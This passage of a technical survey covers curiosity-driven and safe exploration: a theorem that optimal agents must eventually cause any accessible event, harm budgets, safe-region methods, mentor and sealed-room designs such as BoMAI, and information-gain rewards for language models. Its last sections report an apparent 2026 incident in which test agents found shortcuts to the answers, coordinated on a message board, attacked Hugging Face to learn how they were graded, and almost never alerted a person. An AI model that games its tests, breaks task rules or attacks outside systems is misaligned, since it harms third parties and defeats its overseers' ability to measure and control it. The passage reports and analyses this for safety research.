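| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent, after it registers the result | 0.286 | 0.05*R* | *R* is below 5.7 |
| The agent, before it registers the result | 0.070 | 0.05*R* | *R* is below 1.4 |
| Only a neighbor's house | 0.286 | 0 | always |

The agent has some reason for caution in the first two cases but none in the third. Given a choice of doors in the third case, it would even prefer one with a 50% chance of destroying the house, because opening that door yields one bit of information.

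### Agents that must try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agents receive ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and may face any environment that a program could simulate, including random ones.

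Let *V*(*h*ₜ) be the discounted reward the agent can expect after its history *h*ₜ, scaled so that the maximum reward forever counts as 1. Let *V*\*(*h*ₜ) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

*V*\*(*h*ₜ) − *V*(*h*ₜ) → 0 as *t* → ∞, with probability 1

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to bring the average of this gap, taken over its whole life so far, down to zero.

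This standard is low in that it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent that destroys itself on its first step, and then gets zero reward whatever it does, meets the standard in that environment. But the standard is also very demanding, because the agent has to meet it in every computable environment.

The main theorem needs one assumption, called No Heaven. It says that in the true environment the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to the maximum:

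lim sup *V*(*h*ₜ) < 1, with probability 1

Under this assumption, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event *E*,

P(*E* happens or becomes inaccessible) = 1

An event remains accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability *ε* above zero. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine that the agent gives up on a plan, such as opening the door, after trying it *n* times, although it keeps getting the chance to try again.
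2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but would give it the maximum reward forever after one more try.
3. In that environment the best possible value is 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 because it never makes the extra try. The gap doesn't close, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all. It therefore can't give up on any plan.
4. Each try causes *E* with probability at least *ε*. The chance that *E* still hasn't happened after *N* tries is at most (1 − *ε*)ᴺ, which goes to zero.

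If opening a door carries an independent 5% chance of an explosion each time, the chance of avoiding one falls to 49% after 14 openings and to 1% after 90. One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he couldn't rule out that he was missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out.

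The title refers to the case where *E* is the agent's own destruction. If that event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before none of its actions could destroy it. But the theorem covers every event, and a narrow one, such as the destruction of a neighbor's house, may become inaccessible merely because something blocks the agent's way. For weakly optimal agents, the slightly weaker conclusion is that either the event happens or the agent stops getting regular opportunities to cause it.

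### Inq, the inquisitive learner

Before this result, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had designed an agent that meets the strong standard. They call it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan of *m* steps chosen to yield as much information as possible. At each step, the probability of following a given expedition is

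min{1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)), *η* × expected information gain}

where *η* is a constant that the designer sets. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits a one-step expedition to a probability of 1/2 and a two-step expedition to 1/12 per step. Inq decides afresh at each step whether to continue, so it completes a particular two-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/144. This looks inefficient, but an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would keep interrupting its pursuit of reward.

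With *η* set to 1 and information measured in bits, a one-step expedition to toss the loaded coin has a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.211 after one head. For the fair coin, the probability is always 0. For the door that may explode, it is 0.286 at each step, provided no other single action is more informative. Inq values a one-step expedition only by what it expects to learn in that step, so it ignores what an explosion would prevent it from learning later. In this respect, Inq is more reckless than an agent that plans for all the information it could gain in its lifetime.

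Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. It becomes strongly asymptotically optimal as long as its planning horizon doesn't keep growing with age. In a 20 × 20 grid world without traps, a simplified Inq did better than Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true.

### What the theorem leaves open

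The theorem doesn't give a time for the disaster. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* explores infinitely often, but less and less frequently. If each exploration has a 5% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival falls to one half after about 560,000 steps but takes more than 10³⁹ steps to fall to 1%. A real agent might well finish its work long before the limit matters.

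The result applies only to agents guaranteed near-optimal reward in all computable environments, and no program that can actually run has this guarantee in its strong form. An agent that rules out some environments in advance, because its designers have told it that explosions never lead to heaven, can stop exploring. A purely knowledge-seeking agent can also stop when it stands to lose more information than it would gain.

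The ideal reward-maximizer AIXI also lacks the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues use an example to show how it can stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time, and the agent assigns equal probability to this happening and never happening. Trying the second action on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. The agent avoids having to try everything, but it may miss a better reward forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in view of their theorem.

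### A budget for harm

Most work on safe exploration separates harm from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a reward *r* and a cost *c*, and the agent has to

maximize E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

where the sums run over one episode and *d* is the budget. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, give the example of a robot that pays a cost of 1 for each collision while it drives toward a goal. A curiosity bonus goes into the first sum. The agent then maximizes *r*ₜ + *w* × *u*ₜ, where *u*ₜ measures the reducible uncertainty of its world model and *w* is the weight of the bonus. The budget stays the same however large the bonus is, so in principle no amount of information can buy extra harm.

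The budget limits harm only on average. If each episode brings 20 new doors, 5% of such doors explode, and the budget is 0.1 explosions per episode, the agent may open two doors in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes, it would cause about 100 explosions without exceeding its budget. A budget of zero would prevent them, but the agent could never open a door that carried any risk, so it would never learn which ones were harmless.

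A common way to solve such a problem is to turn the budget into a price. The agent maximizes reward minus *λ* times cost, and after each episode the program adjusts the price:

new *λ* = max{0, *λ* + *a* × (cost − *d*)}

where *a* sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent's reward is information about each door, it opens a door as long as 0.286 exceeds 0.05*λ*, which means as long as *λ* is below 5.7. Suppose that *λ* starts at zero, *a* is 1, and costs match their expected values. The agent opens all 20 doors in each of the first seven episodes and causes about seven explosions before the price is high enough to stop it. After that, the price falls by 0.1 per episode until the agent opens all the doors again. It settles into a cycle of one episode with 20 open doors followed by nine with none. The average is exactly 0.1 explosions per episode, but every tenth episode has ten times the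 permitted cost.

Practical algorithms can adjust more smoothly than this, but the example shows why meeting a limit at the end of training is easier than meeting it throughout. Instead of a penalty proportional to the cost, ActSafe uses a logarithmic barrier, which grows without bound as the expected cost approaches *d*. The barrier is meant to keep every update within the limit.

All these methods require designers to specify in advance what counts as harm. This can give the agent an incentive to choose experiments whose harm the cost function doesn't measure, because the agent is rewarded for information and limited only in how much measured harm it causes. If the function counts destroyed houses but not injured people, the agent can run informative experiments that injure people without getting closer to its limit.

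*Guardian* (2025) replaces the budget with a hard rule that permits or forbids each action in each situation, however much the agent would learn from a forbidden one. This prevents violations of the rule instead of limiting them on average, but someone has to know beforehand which actions are safe. The agent can't find out that a forbidden action is harmless by trying it, and it has no other protection if the rule permits a dangerous one. Related systems called safety filters let an agent propose any action and replace those that look unsafe. Filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad, As and colleagues note, because the agent may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects.

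### Expanding a region known to be safe

An agent can learn some facts about danger by approaching it gradually. It starts with a few behaviors that its designers know are safe, gathers data while using them, and adds a new behavior only once the data show that it must be safe too.

For example, suppose a laboratory robot has to keep its expected damage per run at or below 10 units. Heating a sample to 50 degrees is known to cause at most 4 units of damage, and each additional degree adds at most 1, so the robot can go up to 56 degrees. If measurements there show that the damage is at most 5 units, it can then go up to 61. The robot never has to try a temperature without evidence that it is safe.

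Exploring safely in small steps works only if small changes in behavior have small effects. A door that explodes the moment it opens gives no gradual warning, so a robot can learn about it only indirectly, perhaps by scanning it from a distance. The robot also can't cross a dangerous gap between safe settings. If temperatures between 65 and 75 degrees would cause too much damage but 80 degrees would be safe, the robot will never reach 80 and may never learn that it is the best setting.

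ActSafe applies this idea to whole policies. Its world model keeps a range of plausible predictions, and a policy counts as safe only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of them. The two kinds of uncertainty therefore affect the agent differently. If it knows that 5% of doors explode at random, each door it opens adds 0.05 explosions to the expected cost. If it finds a new kind of door and doesn't know whether all such doors explode or none do, the worst plausible model predicts an explosion every time, so the agent leaves the door closed until other evidence rules that model out.

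The agent also uses its uncertainty about each policy's results as its curiosity reward. In the first stage, it ignores the task and tries the policy whose results it is least sure about, choosing only from those it considers safe. As its uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify as safe. In the second stage, it pursues the task. Curiosity helps because an agent that pursued only task rewards might never gather the data it needs to identify more policies as safe.

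As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every episode stays within the budget and the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through safe steps. This is the probability that the model's range of predictions contains the truth. With *δ* = 0.05, the guarantee has up to a 1 in 20 chance of failing for the entire run. Even when it holds, it limits only the expected cost of an episode. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, a known cost function, and known limits on how complicated the environment is and how abruptly it can change.

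The theory also implies slow learning in the worst case that its proof covers. Halving the allowed shortfall from the best reachable reward multiplies the required number of episodes by at least four, and doubling the length of each episode multiplies it by at least 64. The experiments needed far fewer episodes.

### Violations and learning speed in practice

In two simple control tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety limits. A version that relied on its average prediction instead of the worst plausible one did violate them, as did an earlier curious agent with no safety constraint. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

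In harder simulations, where a robot had to navigate from camera images, the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps during which the experimenters didn't count violations. A neural network with random initial weights can't predict what is dangerous, so pessimism based on its predictions isn't useful. This warm-up made up less than 5% of the data. Afterwards, ActSafe violated its constraints far less than earlier methods, and in three tasks with rare rewards it did so only once. It also learned much more than a version that followed only the task reward. The warm-up moves some of the risk to an earlier stage, which is acceptable if that stage can take place in a simulator or under supervision. In the door example, someone would have to open a similar door in a place where an explosion does no harm.

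A curiosity bonus is hard to weight because too much sends the agent into irrelevant areas and too little lets it settle for a poor solution. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bonus with a quota. The agent pursues the task, but its plan must also be expected to resolve a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the best plan for the task already does this, the agent needs no extra exploration. If no safe plan meets the quota, it stops exploring instead of relaxing the safety limit. Unlike an agent rewarded for every bit of information, this one has no incentive to exceed the quota.

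The agent draws a set of possible world models and accepts a plan only if it is safe in all of them, with a margin. The safety guarantee holds only if at least one of the models is close to the truth. If each draw has a 1% chance of being close enough, the agent needs about 300 draws to be 95% confident that at least one is, but if the chance is one in a million, it needs about 3 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover runs with so few.

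On the pendulum, their agent stayed within the limit in every episode and found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes. They also tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around a stack of tires, choosing its actions 60 times a second. The car started with data from earlier real drives. Over three runs, it improved on its starting policy and stayed within its safety limit, whereas a version that considered only the average prediction had more severe collisions.

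In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy immediately. With a budget of 10 and 4 units already incurred, it can take an action if the estimate is 5, but must switch if the estimate is 7.

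The agent practices riskier behavior inside its own world model. An imagined run ends whenever the real agent would have had to fall back on a safe policy, so the agent learns good plans that don't need the fallback. Imagined accidents do no harm, but they can't show whether a real action is dangerous if the model can't already predict it. As with ActSafe, the limit on expected cost holds in every episode with probability 1 − *δ*. Wendl and colleagues also limit the total reward the agent gives up while learning, whereas ActSafe may perform very badly at its task until it has finished exploring.

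Other recent work reports similar guarantees. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats learning the model and enlarging the safe region as a single problem, and reports no violations on classic control tasks. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves safety with probability at least 1 − *Tδ* over *T* rounds of learning. With *δ* = 0.0001, this bound falls to 90% after 1,000 rounds and to zero after 10,000, so longer runs need a smaller *δ*, and therefore more data in each round.

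### Leaving exploration to a mentor

These methods protect the agent with a model of the danger. An agent can also leave exploration to someone who already knows what to avoid. Cohen and colleagues follow their negative theorem with an agent of this kind, called Mentee. It uses nearly the same formula as Inq to decide when to explore, but it explores by letting a mentor choose the action. The formula depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits while the mentor is in charge.

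The probability that Mentee asks its mentor for help provably goes to zero, and in the long run Mentee provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task.

In one experiment, the agent Mentee explored a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose the action in about 7% of steps. It earned more than Inq and two other exploring agents, which fell into traps, and more than the mentor, whose random moves did not keep it near the reward.

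The guarantee doesn't cover the steps that Mentee chooses for itself. If it generalizes badly from what it has seen, it may walk into a danger that its mentor always avoided. Mentee may also never learn facts that the mentor doesn't test. If the mentor passes the door every day without opening it, Mentee soon learns this habit and expects to learn nothing more from watching, without having learned what the door does.

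A mentor could instead veto dangerous actions as they come up. This would interfere less with a capable agent, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach if the mentor can recognize every danger. They doubt that a mentor could do so in complex environments. Unfamiliarity alone may keep a person from ever carrying out a long, disastrous sequence of actions, but the person may still fail to see the danger when a machine proposes it.

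Pessimism can make an agent's own choices safer. A pessimistic agent keeps enough hypotheses to cover, say, 99% of its belief and judges each plan by the worst of them. It hands control to a mentor when its own best plan looks worse than what the mentor would probably achieve. Suppose the agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that opening a door will cause an explosion. It must keep that hypothesis to reach 99%, so it leaves the door alone unless the mentor opens it. An agent that covered only 95% of its belief could discard the hypothesis and open the door. The designer must decide how unlikely a danger has to be before the agent may ignore it. A more cautious setting makes the agent ask for help more often and learn less independently.

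### BoMAI: a human explorer and a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a mentor with physical confinement. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is an idealized design that no computer could run. It works in episodes. A human mentor takes over for an entire episode with probability

min{1, *η* × expected information gain}

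and in all other episodes BoMAI maximizes its reward. Information gain decides when a person should explore, but BoMAI gets no reward for it and so has no reason to seek it for its own sake.

A mentor runs each of BoMAI's episodes with some probability, and the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite. If the probability were 1/*i* in episode *i*, which would satisfy this condition, the mentor would run about 14 of the first million episodes. BoMAI also eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor. Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent's prior has finite entropy.

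The confinement addresses the separate danger that BoMAI might seek power to control its own reward. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and assigns its rewards. Opening the room's door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, so influence over the outside world would come too late to increase it.

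However, BoMAI acts on what it believes, and it might wrongly believe that its reward depends on events outside the room. For example, it might believe that an accomplice could later alter the memory in which the computer stores its score. No past observation would refute this if nobody had ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore give lower prior weight to world models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that modeling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modeling the room alone. If this is right, a severe enough penalty makes it very likely that BoMAI will eventually settle on a model in which outside events can't affect its current reward. The result doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before then.

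The operator also rewards answers that seem right, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI for the best argument against its previous answer. That is reasonable as long as a bad answer does limited damage when someone acts on it outside the room. An explosion after the episode ends would not affect BoMAI's reward, so it would warn the operator about a dangerous door elsewhere only if it expected the warning to earn more reward than leaving it out.

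## Information-seeking in language-model agents

BoMAI uses information gain to decide when a person should explore. Developers of language-model systems now use similar measures to choose which answers to reinforce in training, which searches to reward, and which hypotheses a research program should test next. Language-model agents also look for information that nobody rewarded them for finding, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

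### Bonuses for surprising answers

To train a language model to reason, developers often give it problems with known solutions and reward it only for a correct final answer. The model tends to settle early on a few methods and stop trying others. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) counter this with a curiosity bonus. They first tried counting visits, using a program that sorted answers into cells by content and counted how many fell into each. Most answers landed in the same or neighboring cells, so the counts barely distinguished them.

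They then used the model's own probabilities. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the bonus for an answer of *T* tokens is

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *π*(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the question, *o*ₜ is the *t*-th token, and *π* is the probability the model gave to that token. This is the average surprisal of the answer under the same model that wrote it. It differs from prediction error because it measures how unusual the agent's own action was, not how unexpected its observation was. Dividing by *T* matters too. Without it, the bonus would grow with every extra token, and the model could earn more by rambling.

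A model could still raise the average by writing gibberish, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus. If *r* is the reward for correctness, the total reward is

*r* + *ω* × min(|*r*|/*κ*, *αB*)

where *ω*, *κ* and *α* are constants the designer sets, though *ω* may shrink during training. With *ω* = 1 and *κ* = 4, a correct answer earns between 1 and 1.25, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.75. An unusual wrong answer therefore never outscores a correct one. Among correct answers, training favors the unusual ones, and among wrong answers it penalizes the confident ones most.

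The cap gives less protection on problems the model can't solve. GRPO, one of the training methods used, generates a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, the rewards differ only by the bonus, and the division magnifies those small differences. If four wrong answers score −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 and −0.96, the formulas as they stand push the model toward the most unusual one harder than they would push it toward a correct answer in a group where two of four were right. This may help the model find a new approach or just reward confusion.

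Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, including two years of AIME, an American competition. They also varied how the bonus changed during training:

| Bonus | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 tries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.2 | 41.9 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Linear decrease | 48.7 | 40.4 |
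| Gradual (cosine) decrease | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| High at first, then removed | 50.6 | 48.5 |

A constant bonus brought no average gain, and the model's choices kept fluctuating. Even the best schedule raised average accuracy on each AIME set by only about 2.5 points, which is less than one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. The tables give no margins of error. Dai and colleagues warn that a model could game the bonus but do not describe a case in which one did.

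As a side effect, the bonus kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Under ordinary training, the model gradually became equally confident in both.

A second version of the method rewards disagreement among several estimators, much like the ensembles of world models described earlier. Each estimator is trained on a different sample of past answers and predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The bonus is the standard deviation of these predictions, and it shrank during training as the estimators came to agree. Two estimators raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 46.6%, four raised it to 48.5%, and 16 did hardly better than four.

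### Rewarding what a search reveals

A search agent reasons, sends a query and reads the result, repeating these steps until it answers. If the only reward comes at the end, training can't easily separate useful searches from wasted ones. IGPO, a 2025 method, therefore uses information gain to reward individual search queries. *CIGPO* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that choose which passages to read from a fixed collection of documents.

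*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which searches are worth continuing during training:

1. The program takes a question to which the trainers know the answer.
2. For each unfinished line of search, it calculates a score for the known answer given everything in that line so far, and from this the information gain.
3. It converts the results into probabilities and draws the lines to continue, up to a fixed number per turn.
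4. It carries out the next turn of each chosen line and repeats the process until the searches end or reach a turn limit. Then it updates the model.

Suppose the score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A search that raises this probability from 10% to 40% gains 2 bits, and a misleading page that lowers it from 40% to 20% loses 1 bit. Splitting one search into many turns doesn't increase the total gain, because the intermediate scores cancel.

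This measure differs from an ideal Bayesian agent's information gain, which can be calculated without knowing the answer and is positive for any change in belief. If an agent that is undecided between two answers becomes 90% sure of the wrong one, its Bayesian information gain is 0.531 bits, the same as for the first toss of the loaded coin. Measured against the known answer, the agent loses 2.32 bits. Like the hidden test of Mittal and Gupta, the known answer fixes the question in advance.

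However, the score doesn't show why the probability rose. If a line of search includes the model's own reasoning, a confident lucky guess may raise the score as much as a document that contains the answer. Rewarding only information gain also gives the agent little reason to check what it already believes. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95% before searching, confirming it earns at most 0.07 bits.

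*Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses information gain in distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. Its agents can search text and crop images. Training adjusts the student only on the text it writes, because search results come from outside. The student is therefore not penalized for failing to predict the content of web pages.

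### Surprise as a guide to discovery

Most automated research programs start from a question a person chose. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gets only a dataset and chooses its own questions. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and analyzes the result. The program then looks for more hypotheses that surprise the model.

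"Surprise" here refers to a change in what the model says it believes. The program asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the experimental results and then with them. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. If it says "true" *k* times before seeing the results and *m* times after, its beliefs about how likely the hypothesis is to hold are

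before: Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)
after: Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *m*)

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The two distributions here have averages of (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*) and (1 + *k* + *m*)/(2 + 2*n*). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second from the first, as in ordinary information gain. But the search counts a surprise only if the average belief crosses 50%, and it counts each one as 1, whatever its size.

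Agarwal and colleagues asked the model GPT-4o 30 times before each experiment and 30 times after. The formulas then give results like these:

| "True" before | "True" after | Divergence (bits) | Counts as a surprise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 0.13 | No |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 5.8 | No |
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 10.9 | Yes |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.34 | Yes |

In the first row, the model's answers haven't changed, but the divergence is above zero because the formula treats the second batch of answers as new evidence. The requirement to cross 50% removes this false surprise. It also removes the large change in the second row, because the second distribution still includes the earlier answers, but it keeps the small change in the last row.

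The measure can therefore reward noise. Suppose the model is completely undecided about a hypothesis, and each of its 60 answers is like a fair coin toss. Even if the experiment provides no information, the program would record a surprise about 35% of the time. How much this matters depends on how often the model is undecided.

To choose what to test next, the program arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the earlier results in its branch. It gives each branch the score

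(surprises in the branch)/*N* + *C* √(2 ln *M* / *N*)

where *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *M* is the number of visits to its parent, and *C* sets how strongly the program favors neglected branches. With *C* = 1 and *M* = 12, a branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 1.10, and one with no surprises in 2 visits scores 1.58. The program tries the second one because it has barely explored it.

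With 500 hypotheses per dataset, this method found 5% to 29% more surprises than the alternatives, which included independent proposals and a search that always continued from the most surprising branch. It did best on 17 of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics.

The model's weights don't change during the search, so it doesn't permanently learn from a surprising result. The same hypothesis, reworded in another branch, could count as surprising again, and the program removes duplicates only at the end. In practice, this search method produced few duplicates. Only the search procedure uses the reward, so the model isn't trained to seek surprise.

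### Checking the surprises against people

To check whether the program's discoveries would also surprise people, Agarwal and colleagues recruited raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field. Three raters judged each of 1,620 hypotheses. These came from searches that used either Bayesian surprise or a simpler reward, in which the program directly asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives average human ratings from 0 to 1:

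| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Asking the model whether it is surprised gives very different results from measuring how its answers change. But people found hypotheses chosen by Bayesian surprise no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to interest and usefulness being subjective. It may also mean that surprising people isn't a good way to find things they want to know.

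The survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether its result surprised them. The human surprise rating therefore presumably compares their beliefs with the experiment's outcome, which would make it similar to Bayesian surprise by design. Raters typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, and some said they knew little about the subject. The overall rating of 0.67 is also higher than the rating in any of the three familiarity groups (0.62 to 0.66), so it can't be an ordinary average of them.

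Most surprises were hypotheses that the model had rated likely but the data didn't support. A program could collect many of these by proposing plausible claims that a dataset is too small to confirm. Mistakes in the analysis can also look like discoveries. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and found about 98% of them valid and correctly carried out, but a search for surprises tends to select the faulty ones. If 10% of sound experiments and all faulty ones produced surprises, a 2% error rate would make about 17% of the surprises false. They also report that the model occasionally invents attributes that aren't in the data, and they call for human oversight and peer review.

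### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, mentioned earlier as a case of agents acquiring resources, began with a test in which OpenAI gave each of tens of thousands of agents a program to break into. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and use only a specified weakness, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way.

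*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers without completing their tasks, but they thought a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, no such grader existed, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting those answers. Instead, they tried to find out how the grading worked, hoping that data held by Hugging Face would contain clues. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the grading seemed to be a stronger motive for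 the attack than stealing solutions.

They base this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared systems or accounts | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
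| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. However, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to sort the agents by motive, and had no time to check its work carefully. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

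### Explanations other than curiosity

The agents mostly treated information as a means to an end. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Another agent planned an experiment on the grader but dropped it shortly before submitting its answer. It was already more than 90% confident in its approach and put the risk that the experiment would spoil its own task at over 10%. If it had valued the knowledge for its own sake, its remaining doubt would have been a reason to continue.

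Some agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to produce information that only others would see. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents would not do this, because their goal is to gain knowledge themselves. A wish to help other agents explains this behavior better, and many agents expressed that wish in their reasoning. The agents may also have treated requests on the message board as instructions. One researcher noted that their training had included collaboration in certain cases.

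Other behavior looks more like curiosity. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something interesting. One considered helping another agent partly for the "intellectual value" of the work. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who thought the attacker "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. Curiosity could explain this behavior, but so could a learned habit of collecting whatever might prove useful, like that of the maze agent that gathered more keys than it could use.

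OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Similar behavior had appeared during training in May, when an agent got a spreadsheet task that unintentionally depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for outside access. Agents later used a message board and reached the internet during training, which may have taught the research model that such methods worked. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training.

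A separate OpenAI statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability within the test's rules, while the agents tried to get a passing score.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can break rules to get information for a task. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulative. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did.

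The agents' information-seeking is only weak evidence that any of them had curiosity as a final goal, because nearly all of them had a practical use for the information. A better test would give similar agents tasks they can solve, tell them exactly how the grading works, and leave other information within reach but off limits. An agent whose only goal was to pass would have little reason to look at that information.
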